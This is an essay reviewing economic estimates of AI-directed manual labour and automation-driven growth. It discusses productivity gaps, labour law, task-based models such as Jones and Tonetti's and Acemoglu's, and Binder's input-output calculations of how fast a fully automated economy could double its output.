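The worker factor is based partly on pay, which is a poor measure of skill. A labourer may earn $26 an hour rather than $13 because he lives in an expensive city, belongs to a union or does more dangerous work. Pay differences between countries are even less informative, since a builder who moves from a poor country to a rich one can multiply his pay without learning anything new.

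Direct measurements of output are better evidence, and they show a smaller gap for simple work. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) found that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the mean in the least complex jobs and 32% in jobs of medium complexity. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker better than 99% of colleagues produces about 1.4 times the mean in the least complex jobs and 1.7 times in jobs of medium complexity. To double the average worker's output, AI direction would therefore have to lift that worker past more than 99% of today's workers in the same job.

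Instructions would also have to give other workers the abilities that make the best workers good. An earpiece can pass on knowledge, such as where to find a fault in a boiler, but it can't give someone stronger arms or steadier hands. Kanazawa and colleagues (2022) studied an AI system in Yokohama, Japan, that suggested routes where taxi drivers were likely to find customers. It helped only the less skilled drivers and closed 14% of the productivity gap between them and the skilled ones. The system addressed one part of the job and was much less capable than the AI that Davidson and Hadshar have in mind, but it tested their mechanism, and most of the gap remained.

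The firm factor has a similar problem. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Threefold gaps are easier to find in output per worker, but that measure also reflects how much machinery each worker has, which better planning does not supply. Bloom and colleagues' *Does Management Matter?* (2013) found that free management consulting raised productivity in Indian textile factories by 17% in the first year. AI managers might do much better than consultants, but tripling productivity would take a 200% increase, nearly twelve times as large.

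The number of manual workers can double only where they make up at most half of the workforce now. Farming and industry employ about half the world's workers, and many people in services also do manual work as cleaners, cooks, drivers and carers. A doubling is more plausible in rich countries, if people who lose office jobs accept manual ones instead of retiring or living on benefits. It also depends on AI replacing most office work first, so it would result from that loss of office jobs rather than from AI directing workers.

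Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent and that nothing else runs short. They probably overlap, because the most productive firms also tend to hire the most productive workers, and part of the threefold gap between firms may be the twofold gap between workers counted again. Machines may run short too. Suppose the stock of machines stays fixed and earns a third of income, as in a common textbook model with an elasticity of substitution of one. If *F* is the gain from better-run firms, *W* the gain per worker and *N* the increase in the number of workers, then

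increase in output = *F* × (*W* × *N*)^(2/3)

With Davidson and Hadshar's values of 3, 2 and 2, output rises 7.6-fold. If AI direction closes only half of each productivity gap in proportional terms (*F* = 1.73 and *W* = 1.41) and the manual workforce grows by half, output rises about 2.9-fold. The formula underestimates the gain where machines stand idle at night, since a second shift could nearly double their output. Even so, a tenfold gain looks closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle.

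David Manheim, a policy researcher, raises the opposite objection. He argues that Davidson and Hadshar assume that worker productivity follows a normal distribution, but the real distribution may have a fat tail, with a few people producing many times the average. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25% of the mean, the worker at the 99th percentile produces 1.6 times the mean. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, a standard fat-tailed curve, the same worker produces 5 times the mean. If AI could bring everyone to that level, the worker factor alone would be 5.

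Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied that studies of measured output usually find something close to a normal distribution, and that clearly skewed distributions appear mainly in elite knowledge work. Manheim answers that researchers mostly measure jobs in which nobody could be ten times better. An assembly-line worker, for example, can't outpace the line, however talented she is. He has a point about the measurements, but the same constraint would limit a worker taking instructions from an AI unless someone also redesigned the line. A fat tail therefore strengthens the case for large gains more in work such as repair or construction planning, where one good decision can save weeks, than in lifting and packing.

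AI-directed labour could become common even if Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the gain is far too high. A firm might let AI direct all its manual workers for a 10% rise in output, or because AI managers cost less than human ones.

### What could limit AI-directed labour

Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Yet millions of people drive for ride-hailing apps, and the Alibaba workers preferred instructions from a machine. Whether workers refuse probably depends on their alternatives, the pay and how closely the software monitors them. In a review of earlier research, YeckehZaare notes that workers may avoid tasks that require tracking, and that those under more algorithmic monitoring report less trust. The version that uses constant body-camera video has the largest promised gains, but people are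 also most likely to refuse it because it would be far more intrusive than a ride-hailing app.

Labour law limits what AI may decide more than what it may recommend. An AI system can't legally employ anyone, so Andon Labs employs Luna's staff. An EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. In the United States, Colorado had passed a law on AI in employment decisions by July 2025 and California was considering bills, according to Fortune (2025), which also describes managers who ask chatbots whether to fire someone. The process at Luna's shop, where people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out, might well satisfy a rule like the EU's. Laws of this kind make a person responsible for the decision without ensuring that the person thinks about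 it.

An agent also needs someone's money and identity. Luna used a company credit card. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow until the work is complete and lists workers' cryptocurrency wallets, which makes payment easier for a program without a bank account. These arrangements give workers little protection. One of the February study's two researchers followed an Instagram page, as a posting requested, and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Workers also cannot easily tell what a job is for. Mehta and Deshkumar found postings that sought fake accounts or someone to impersonate a job applicant. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 postings, with one false alarm. If platforms or governments respond with strict identity checks on requesters, every agent will need a person or company willing to vouch for it.

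Checking physical work remotely is a burden for both sides. On RentAHuman in May, 37% of listings required photographs, 31% proof of identity and 19% repeated checks. These requirements take workers' time or reduce their privacy, and photographs can miss unfinished work, such as a floor left dirty under a bed.

Continuous video would reveal more. One picture a second over an eight-hour shift makes 28,800 pictures. Assuming an AI model needs 250 tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for data) to process each picture, and a million tokens cost $1, watching one worker would cost $7.20 a day. That would add less than 5% to the wage of an American labourer on $20 an hour. Where a day's work costs $10, it would add 72%, and a human supervisor who watches 20 people may be cheaper.

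AI direction should therefore spread first in work whose results are easy to check. A ride-hailing app can use a phone's location and the passenger's complaint to check whether the driver did the job, but a program that hires a plasterer may not detect poor work until the wall cracks.

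## What task-based economic models predict

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on output use task-based models, which treat production as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Their results differ greatly. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), concludes that if machines could do all production work, growth would rise dramatically and workers' share of income would fall towards zero.

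### How the model works

A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and packs 40 boxes in that time, which costs the firm 50 cents a box. A robot that costs $30 an hour and packs 50 boxes costs 60 cents a box, so the firm keeps the worker. It will switch if a faster robot packs 75 boxes an hour for the same $30 (40 cents each), or if the worker's wage rises to $25 (62.5 cents each). Rising wages can therefore cause automation even when machines stay the same.

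In a survey of task-based models, Restrepo describes two opposite effects of automating a task. Automation lowers costs, which raises output, but it also takes work away from the people who used to do the task.

A firm that switches just as the two costs become equal saves nothing that day. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the gain comes later, because machines keep improving at a task while people barely do. If the robot costs 50 cents a box on the day of the switch and gets 4% cheaper every year, a box will cost 22 cents after 20 years.

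The model then combines the tasks into total output. If *y* is the amount done of each task, the usual formula is

output = (average of *y*^((*s* − 1)/*s*))^(*s*/(*s* − 1))

where *s* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *s* is below one, the tasks are complements, and no amount of one can fully replace another. At *s* = 0.5 the formula gives the harmonic mean. An economy with two tasks that does 100 units of one and 1 unit of the other has an output of 1.98. If the first task became unlimited and free, output would rise only to 2. As *s* approaches zero, output equals the amount of the scarcest task.

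Economists call the scarce tasks bottlenecks or weak links. A well-known example is the rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger. When it failed in 1986, the shuttle exploded, however good its other parts were.

The elasticity of 5.5 between tractors and horses, mentioned earlier, is compatible with an *s* below one. It measures how easily one can replace the other in the same task, such as ploughing, whereas *s* measures how well extra ploughing makes up for a lack of harvesting. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, and the tasks are complements.

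Nobody can measure *s* directly. Most studies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that *s* must be lower, because part of the measured flexibility comes from firms moving tasks from people to machines. The evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement. Their January 2026 draft cites a literature survey to support a value of 0.5, and their March draft cites the same survey to support 0.3.

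### Acemoglu's estimate and its revisions

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu relied on a standard result that, for small changes, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average fraction of cost that firms save on those tasks. TFP is the output from a given quantity of labour and capital.

He estimated that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that firms could profitably use it for 23% of those within ten years. This gives 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments with AI writing and customer-support tools suggested a saving of about 27% on labour costs. Since labour is only slightly more than half of the total cost, he put the overall saving at 14.4%. The result is

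4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used larger inputs in September 2025. It estimated that generative AI could substantially affect about 40% of GDP and assumed that labour cost savings would grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. It projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Acemoglu's method gives almost the same figure for 2035 if 40% of the economy is exposed, firms use AI for 23% of that, and they save 30% on labour. Most of the difference from his estimate therefore comes from doubling the number of exposed tasks.

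Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices in 2024. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade. One weak point in Acemoglu's calculation is the 23% figure, which came from a study of computer vision, not language models. With his 14.4% saving, AI would have to affect about half the economy to produce a 7% gain. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that people in high-income countries could at least partly delegate 48.7% of their task time. That would be just enough, but only if employers used all of that potential.

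Acemoglu's calculation is best read as an estimate for the AI tools of 2023. He did not allow for AI learning tasks outside the original 20%, many of which the agents of 2026 can do. His method also becomes unreliable for large changes, because it holds each task's share of the economy constant. If AI made half of all tasks nearly free, people would spend a different fraction of their income on those tasks, and the effect on output would depend heavily on *s*.

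### Automating 95% of tasks

Suppose machines do a fraction *b* of equally important tasks at negligible cost, and people do the rest. Before automation, *L* workers spread evenly over all the tasks and produce an output of *L*. The derivation has three steps:

1. The machines do an unlimited amount of their tasks. Because the exponent (*s* − 1)/*s* is negative when *s* is below one, these tasks contribute zero to the average in the formula.
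2. The workers crowd into the remaining fraction 1 − *b*, so the amount done of each remaining task rises from *L* to *L*/(1 − *b*).
3. The average is therefore (1 − *b*) × (*L*/(1 − *b*))^((*s* − 1)/*s*). Raising it to the power *s*/(*s* − 1) gives

output = *L* × (1 − *b*)^(1/(*s* − 1))

For *b* = 0.95, the result depends on the elasticity and on what happens to the workers whose tasks the machines take over:

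| Elasticity *s* | Output if workers move to the remaining 5% of tasks | Output if they stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 20 times | No change |
| 0.2 | 42 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 72 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 400 times | 20 times |

The two columns always differ by a factor of 20, because moving everyone into a twentieth of the tasks puts 20 times as many workers on each. Jones and Tonetti's own formula for the gain corresponds to the last column, so it gives much smaller numbers.

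The same choice affects their estimate for office work. They assume that a third of GDP pays for cognitive labour and that AI does all of this work, in unlimited quantity. At *s* = 0.3, their formula gives a gain of about 19%, which they round down to 18%. This figure assumes that all the former office workers stay idle. If those workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, with machines unchanged, output would rise by about 48%. Part of Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate relies on the same movement of workers. Some former office workers would not move, so the true gain probably lies between the two figures.

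Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, reports a similar result from Charles Jones's article in that journal. In Jones's article, replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by only 19%, even though it amounts to automating half of the economy's inputs. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives this figure when *s* is 0.2 and the replaced workers stay idle. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, and making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by around 2% for most elasticities near one half.

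In the 95% example, people earn nearly all the income whichever elasticity applies, because the automated tasks have become so cheap that buyers spend almost nothing on them. Machines' share of the value has fallen almost to zero, even though they do 95% of the tasks.

That result holds only if the machines' costs are negligible. At *s* = 0.5, if machines do 95% of tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, about two-thirds of all spending still goes to them. Their cost would have to fall to a millionth of the human cost for their share to drop below 2%. Software might get that cheap for some tasks, but a robot that lifts bricks is less likely to, because it needs metal, motors and electricity.

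The two shares can move in opposite directions at less extreme costs too. Suppose machines do half of all tasks at the same cost as people, and so receive half of all spending. If their share of tasks then rises to 80% and their cost falls to a hundredth of the human cost, their share of spending falls from 50% to 29% at *s* = 0.5.

Computers are a partial real-world example. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Jones and Tonetti treat this as evidence that *s* is below one. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers only one kind of machine, and the share paid to capital as a whole rose over the same period.

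### Jones and Tonetti's account of the past

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who teach at Stanford, used the task model to explain past growth before they simulated the future. TFP in American private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They divide this growth into two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

In Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Since capital received 35% of income on average, this difference contributed about 1.3 points a year to growth, slightly more than the total. General improvement, which includes people getting better at their tasks and anything that raises productivity everywhere, such as better-quality products, was at most −0.1% a year.

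They also estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if firms had kept using better machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950. The machines would have become excellent at those tasks, but the tasks left to people would have increasingly held back output.

These results depend on how many tasks machines took over, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people did in 1950 and firms still need. They then had a model estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. Across private business as a whole, tasks were on average 33% automated in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

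The 81% figure counts work done by every earlier machine, from the combine harvester to the spreadsheet, so it is consistent with the much lower estimates of what AI does. It excludes work that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. People do much of that work, so 81% probably overstates machines' share of all tasks today.

Capital's share of income fell from 35% in 1950 to 33% in 2000. If ChatGPT's estimates are roughly right, the share of tasks done by machines more than doubled over the same period.

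The estimates could easily be wrong. Jones and Tonetti warn in their January draft that ChatGPT is the weak link in their results. The printed instructions to ChatGPT for car making even include a line about what fraction of farms had automated a task, apparently left over from another sector. In the March draft, halving the assumed rate of automation cuts the minimum lead of machines over people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and general improvement could then account for nearly all the growth. The conclusion that automation caused most past growth therefore depends on an automation rate that nobody has checked independently.

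### Three possible futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research, which creates a feedback loop they call a flywheel. Part of each year's output pays for new ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and pays for more ideas.

The flywheel starts slowly in the simulation, which begins in 2020 with growth of about 2% a year. In the January draft, with *s* set at 0.5, output per person is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The trend alone would raise output per person by 49% between 2020 and 2040. In the March draft, with *s* at 0.3, the gain in 2060 is 13%. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raised it to 15% in slides from May.

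They consider three assumptions about the last human tasks:

| What happens to human tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them at some date | Rises to 100% | Accelerates without limit |
| 3% of tasks always need people | Falls to zero | Slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |
| Their share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Stays near 37% | Keeps accelerating for more than a century |

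These three paths look almost the same for the next 75 years, with growth rising gradually in all of them. Then growth explodes in one economy and nearly stops in another. If the model is right, we can't tell from today's growth figures which path the economy is on.

The March draft includes a faster scenario in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry. Machines then improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Economic growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income means the equations have broken down, since a real economy would first run short of something they leave out. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual long-run rate, so its dates are not forecasts.

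Jones and Tonetti give a formula that approximately determines whether growth can keep accelerating:

strength of the flywheel ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − *s*)) / growth of output

Growth eventually explodes in the model if the strength is above 1. The strength is just below 1 if people improve by 0.5% a year, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by 3% a year and *s* is 0.3. It rises to about 2 if machines take over tasks at the computer industry's rate of about 4% a year. With the 1.7% rate and the January draft's *s* of 0.5, it is 1.3. At the 1.7% rate, whether growth eventually explodes therefore depends on which of the two defensible values of *s* is used, but the choice barely changes the forecast for 2040.

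### If machines can do everything

Trammell and Korinek start from the opposite case, in which capital can replace labour throughout production. In their simplest version, output is the sum of what machines produce and what people produce. Each machine can build a certain number of new machines a year, so output grows as fast as the number of machines, even if technology stops improving.

Suppose people produce 60% of output and machines 40%, and owners reinvest enough to expand the stock of machines by 15% a year. After 20 years, the machines produce 16 times as much, total output has risen about sevenfold, and labour's share has fallen from 60% to 8%. Workers still earn as much as before because they produce the same amount and employers don't need to pay them less than they would pay for a machine with the same output.

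Wages could also rise or fall. If people and machines are close but imperfect substitutes, abundant machines make human work more valuable and wages grow quickly. If investors can earn more from robots than from tools for workers, they may move their money to robots, and workers with fewer tools will produce and earn less. Workers' share of income can shrink even if demand for their labor holds steady. Trammell and Korinek point out that real spending on horses has not approached zero, although horses do a much smaller share of work than they once did.

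Land and other natural resources might stop this kind of growth. They receive less than 5% of income today. Trammell and Korinek assume that this share stays constant, which means an elasticity of one between land and everything else. In the long run,

growth of output = growth of productivity / (1 − share of income from inputs that can multiply)

If productivity grows by 1.2% a year and a third of income goes to the owners of machines, output grows by 1.8% a year. If machines can do all human work and their owners receive 95% of income, with landowners receiving the rest, output grows by 24% a year. But if land and machines are complements, scarce land eventually replaces labour as the limit on output, and landowners' share of income rises towards 100%.

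Growth depends on which tasks still need people. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human labour, but consumer goods still need people. In one special case, where the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour in consumer goods is one, labour keeps a constant share of the income from those goods while output grows rapidly. If the number of machines grows by 30% a year and machines earn a third of that income, consumption grows by 10% a year. The need for human nurses and teachers would slow the growth of consumption but not of industry, which can expand without them.

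Three other models explicitly represent when the last human tasks are automated. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that technology steadily automates more complex ones. If there is no limit to the complexity of tasks that people can do, and automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if machines displace people from tasks faster than investment raises demand for their work in the remaining ones.

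Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that makes it possible to do all valuable work with enough computing power. In his model, machines take over all bottleneck work as computing power grows, though people may keep some supplementary work. Output then grows with computing power. A worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power that could do the same job, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

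Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) derives the timing of automation from investment. In the model, companies spend on chips and better algorithms, which together determine how many tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the proceeds pays for more chips. The model includes costs for expanding too quickly, and users can change its assumptions on a website. Its forecasts depend on an assumed relationship between computing power and automated tasks, and no one has observed that relationship for most physical work.

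Jones and Tonetti list Korinek and Suh's paper and Epoch's model among the works that find explosive growth possible if AI automates both goods production and research. Their own first path also leads to explosive growth, but later.

### What separates fast results from slow ones

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' view that weak links seriously constrain growth. That is true of the very long run, but the two simulations in the March draft differ substantially only in how fast machines improve. Both use an elasticity *s* of 0.3 and the same three assumptions about the last tasks. Faster improvement raises growth in 2040 from little more than 2% to nearly 10%. By contrast, lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.3 between drafts, along with other revisions, reduced the gain in 2060 only from 19% to 13%.

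Whether a model predicts fast or slow growth therefore depends on how soon it assumes machines can do the last human tasks that limit growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, takes this view. It reports that Jones's newest draft uses an *s* of 0.2 and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots as capable as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year.

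The blogger's forecast requires much faster automation than the historical rate in the model. If people still do 19% of tasks and machines take on 1.7% of the remainder each year, the human share will take about 170 years to fall to 1%. To get there in ten years, machines would have to take on about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year. His main evidence is AI's rapid progress on computer-based tasks, which he expects to extend to physical ones. Driverless cars give a reason to doubt this, since they took years longer than their makers expected to go from mostly working to working without a driver.

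Jones expects some tasks to need people for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. The blogger replies that industry won't need the tasks that resist automation in order to expand. This is a good objection to the kindergarten example but a weaker one to the wiring example, because someone has to install the electrical systems in new factories too. Listing the human tasks in mining, construction, chip making and power generation, and tracking each year how many of them robots can do, could narrow the disagreement.

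Two theoretical papers also suggest that complementary tasks need not slow automation permanently. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task by collecting data while they do it. When tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks where machines are least productive, which generates the data machines need to improve at them. Machines eventually take over every task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both papers show that such outcomes are possible, but not that real machines improve fast enough to produce them.

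Jones's argument has some historical support. Electricity, engines and computers all spread through the American economy, yet income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Computers today are roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best ones of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's summary of his argument. But people remained essential in every major sector throughout that period, so the record is good evidence that partial automation leaves growth steady, but it doesn't show what happens when people are no longer essential.

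None of these models distinguishes directing work from performing it, so a forecast of the labour share is a poor guide to how much of the economy AI would direct. Jones and Tonetti's list of car-making tasks includes management as one category among many. Suppose AI took over 95% of tasks, including all the management, and people kept only repair, lifting and care. If machines were cheap enough, those people would earn nearly all the income while following an AI system's instructions. If capital instead received 100% of income, the money would go to the machines' owners, who might still make the important decisions.

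## How fast production run by machines could grow, and what could stop it

If machines could do all the work of making more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Growth would depend on how quickly mines, power stations and factories could produce more of themselves. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving uses American industrial statistics to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year with today's production methods.

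This claim is about what could happen after full automation, not whether it will come. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that AI won't automate everything, and that they may be right. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder has shown that fast growth is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

### From an input-output table to a growth rate

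An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting show how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The latest detailed American tables cover about 400 industries in 2017.

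Binder adds data on the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and on how fast they wear out. In the basic calculation there is no foreign trade and nobody consumes anything, so all output goes back into production. For each good,

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + *g* × capital in place

where *g* is the growth rate. The last term is needed because an economy that grows by 10% a year must add 10% to its furnaces, lorries and power lines. For all industries together, the equation is *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*. Here *x* lists the outputs, and *A*, *D* and *B* are tables of the inputs, replacements and capital needed per dollar of output. The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the largest *g* that satisfies the equation for every industry at once.

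A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. It has 200 identical machines, which can either smelt metal or build more machines. In a year, one machine can produce half a tonne of metal or use half a tonne to build one new machine. A tenth of the machines wear out every year.

1. The economy puts 100 machines to work on smelting, and they produce 50 tonnes of metal.
2. The other 100 machines turn that metal into 100 new machines.
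3. Twenty old machines wear out, so the stock grows by 80, or 40%.

Any other division of the machines gives slower growth. If 150 of them smelt, the remaining 50 can build only 50 new machines, so the stock grows by 15% and 50 tonnes of metal are left over. If only 50 smelt, there is too little metal, and the stock again grows by 15%. An economy can therefore grow at the maximum rate only with one particular mix of industries, and an economy with a different mix has to change it first.

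In the same example, growth falls from 40% to 20% if people take 40 of the new machines for their own use. It rises from 40% to 90% if the machines instead work twice as many hours without wearing out sooner. If each machine needs a robot operator that costs a tenth as much to build as the machine and lasts as long, growth falls only from 40% to about 35%.

### Doubling times with present methods

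Binder's growth rates compound continuously, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate. The table shows his main results as doubling times in months, and each row adds one more obstacle.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with normal stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
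| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots can work around the clock but equipment still has to cool and tools still wear out. "About a year" is therefore a fair summary for an economy that runs day and night and reinvests everything. Including consumption lengthens this to between 15 and 26 months. Calculations for other industrial countries gave results similar to the American ones.

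Robots and computers add little to the total because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 when produced at the scale of the car industry. A server, with its share of a data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces more than a hundred workers. The number of workers replaced depends on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and that estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%.

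Binder states that even a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly, but in his own results it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now. That is still extremely fast by historical standards, but the uncertainty about computing is much wider than tenfold.

A robot's payback time is much shorter than the economy's doubling time, though the two are easy to confuse. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour saves its purchase price in wages in about six weeks. Its owner can then buy another robot, but only if a factory has the capacity to make one. Doubling the whole economy also requires doubling the robot factory, the steelworks that supplies it and the power station that runs both.

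Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. At the growth rate Binder finds before accounting for delays, an economy running around the clock would be nearly five times as large after two years. A factory that takes two years to become useful would have to be built with the resources of an economy about a fifth the size of the one in which it starts operating. If buildings take a year to come into use and equipment takes six months, the economy's doubling time rises from 11 to 15 months. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. Binder counts roughly half of the construction time as delay because builders commit materials gradually.

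Metal shortages would slow growth only slightly. As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment for each tonne, but the growing economy consists mostly of steel and concrete, and iron ore is plentiful. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. Together with a smaller increase for iron, this would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year.

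Energy is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building an economy four times as large would use most of the rest. Coal would last, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 a year. With nuclear power, it would fall to 0.50.

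The table above allows for depletion by doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, a milder assumption than either of these. If construction delays cut growth by the same proportion as in the table, an economy powered by solar or nuclear energy would take roughly 20 months to double, even if none of its output were consumed. Four hours of storage is also too little for factories that run all night.

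### The transition from today's economy

Today's mix of industries is far from the one that would grow fastest. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 4.7% to nearly 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Reaching that mix would require building the extra machine shops and steelworks with the few that exist now.

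Binder models how fast 71 broader sectors could grow through this change if a planner always chose the best investments and people's consumption never fell below today's level. Machinery output would double within months because it starts so small. Electricity is the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and power stations need a great deal of capital for each dollar of output. Binder finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

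The estimate that electricity could double in about four years counts from when AI can do all the work, and it also depends on investment. If the economy can invest up to half its output and new capital takes six months to become useful, doubling takes 4.3 years. If investment is limited to 30% of output and new capital takes a year to become useful, it takes nearly seven.

Prices of physical goods would probably rise at first, because investors would compete with consumers for machinery, metal and building workers. Binder thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. AI-directed labour, with its claimed tenfold gain in output, would also be most useful during this period.

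A real economy has no such planner. Investors would sometimes build the wrong things, and some would wait to see whether the technology worked. But the economy would probably have moved towards automation before AI could do everything, which would shorten the transition.

### Faster methods

So far Binder has assumed that robots do exactly what human workers do now, in the same factories. Later in the series, he lets production methods change without assuming any new technology. His central estimate for the maximum growth rate then rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

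Part of the improvement comes from leaving out what only people need. A mine without miners doesn't need canteens, payroll systems or cabs on its lorries, and its owner needs far less office space. He is most confident about this change. He also assumes that AI would bring average factories closer to the standard of the best ones.

Equipment would also be cheaper and wear out sooner, because owners would do better to replace it than to build it to last. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would account for a negligible share of output for nearly all its life.

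The least expected way to speed up growth could be to return to old technology. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the amount of capital needed for each tonne of steel. If labour were free, the maximum growth rate calculated from the 1947 tables would be more than twice the rate from the 2017 tables. A robot economy might therefore copy the steel mills of 1947, which used many workers and modest equipment, and fill the jobs with robots.

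These improvements are less certain than the basic result. For instance, economists have estimated how firms substitute labour for machinery from small changes in wages, but Binder applies those estimates to a fall of more than 90% in the cost of labour. He also does not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the new methods. The four-to-eight-month figure is best read as a sign that production could grow faster than present methods allow.

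He then considers whether energy could limit growth. In principle, a solar power system built to last one year instead of 25 could take between about ten days and a month to produce the energy needed to copy itself and its factories. The design uses solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. The estimate also covers only energy, while chips and robots have longer supply chains that are much harder to analyse from physics.

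### Converting growth into a share

Suppose that production run entirely by machines has reached 0.1% of total output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. The ratio of machine-run output to the rest then grows by a factor of 2/1.02, or 1.96, each year. It starts at 1 to 999, so the two halves are equal after

ln(999) / ln(2/1.02) = 10.3 years

The sector's share of all output is 3% after five years, 18% after eight and half after about ten. Someone who judged the sector by its size in year five would probably dismiss it.

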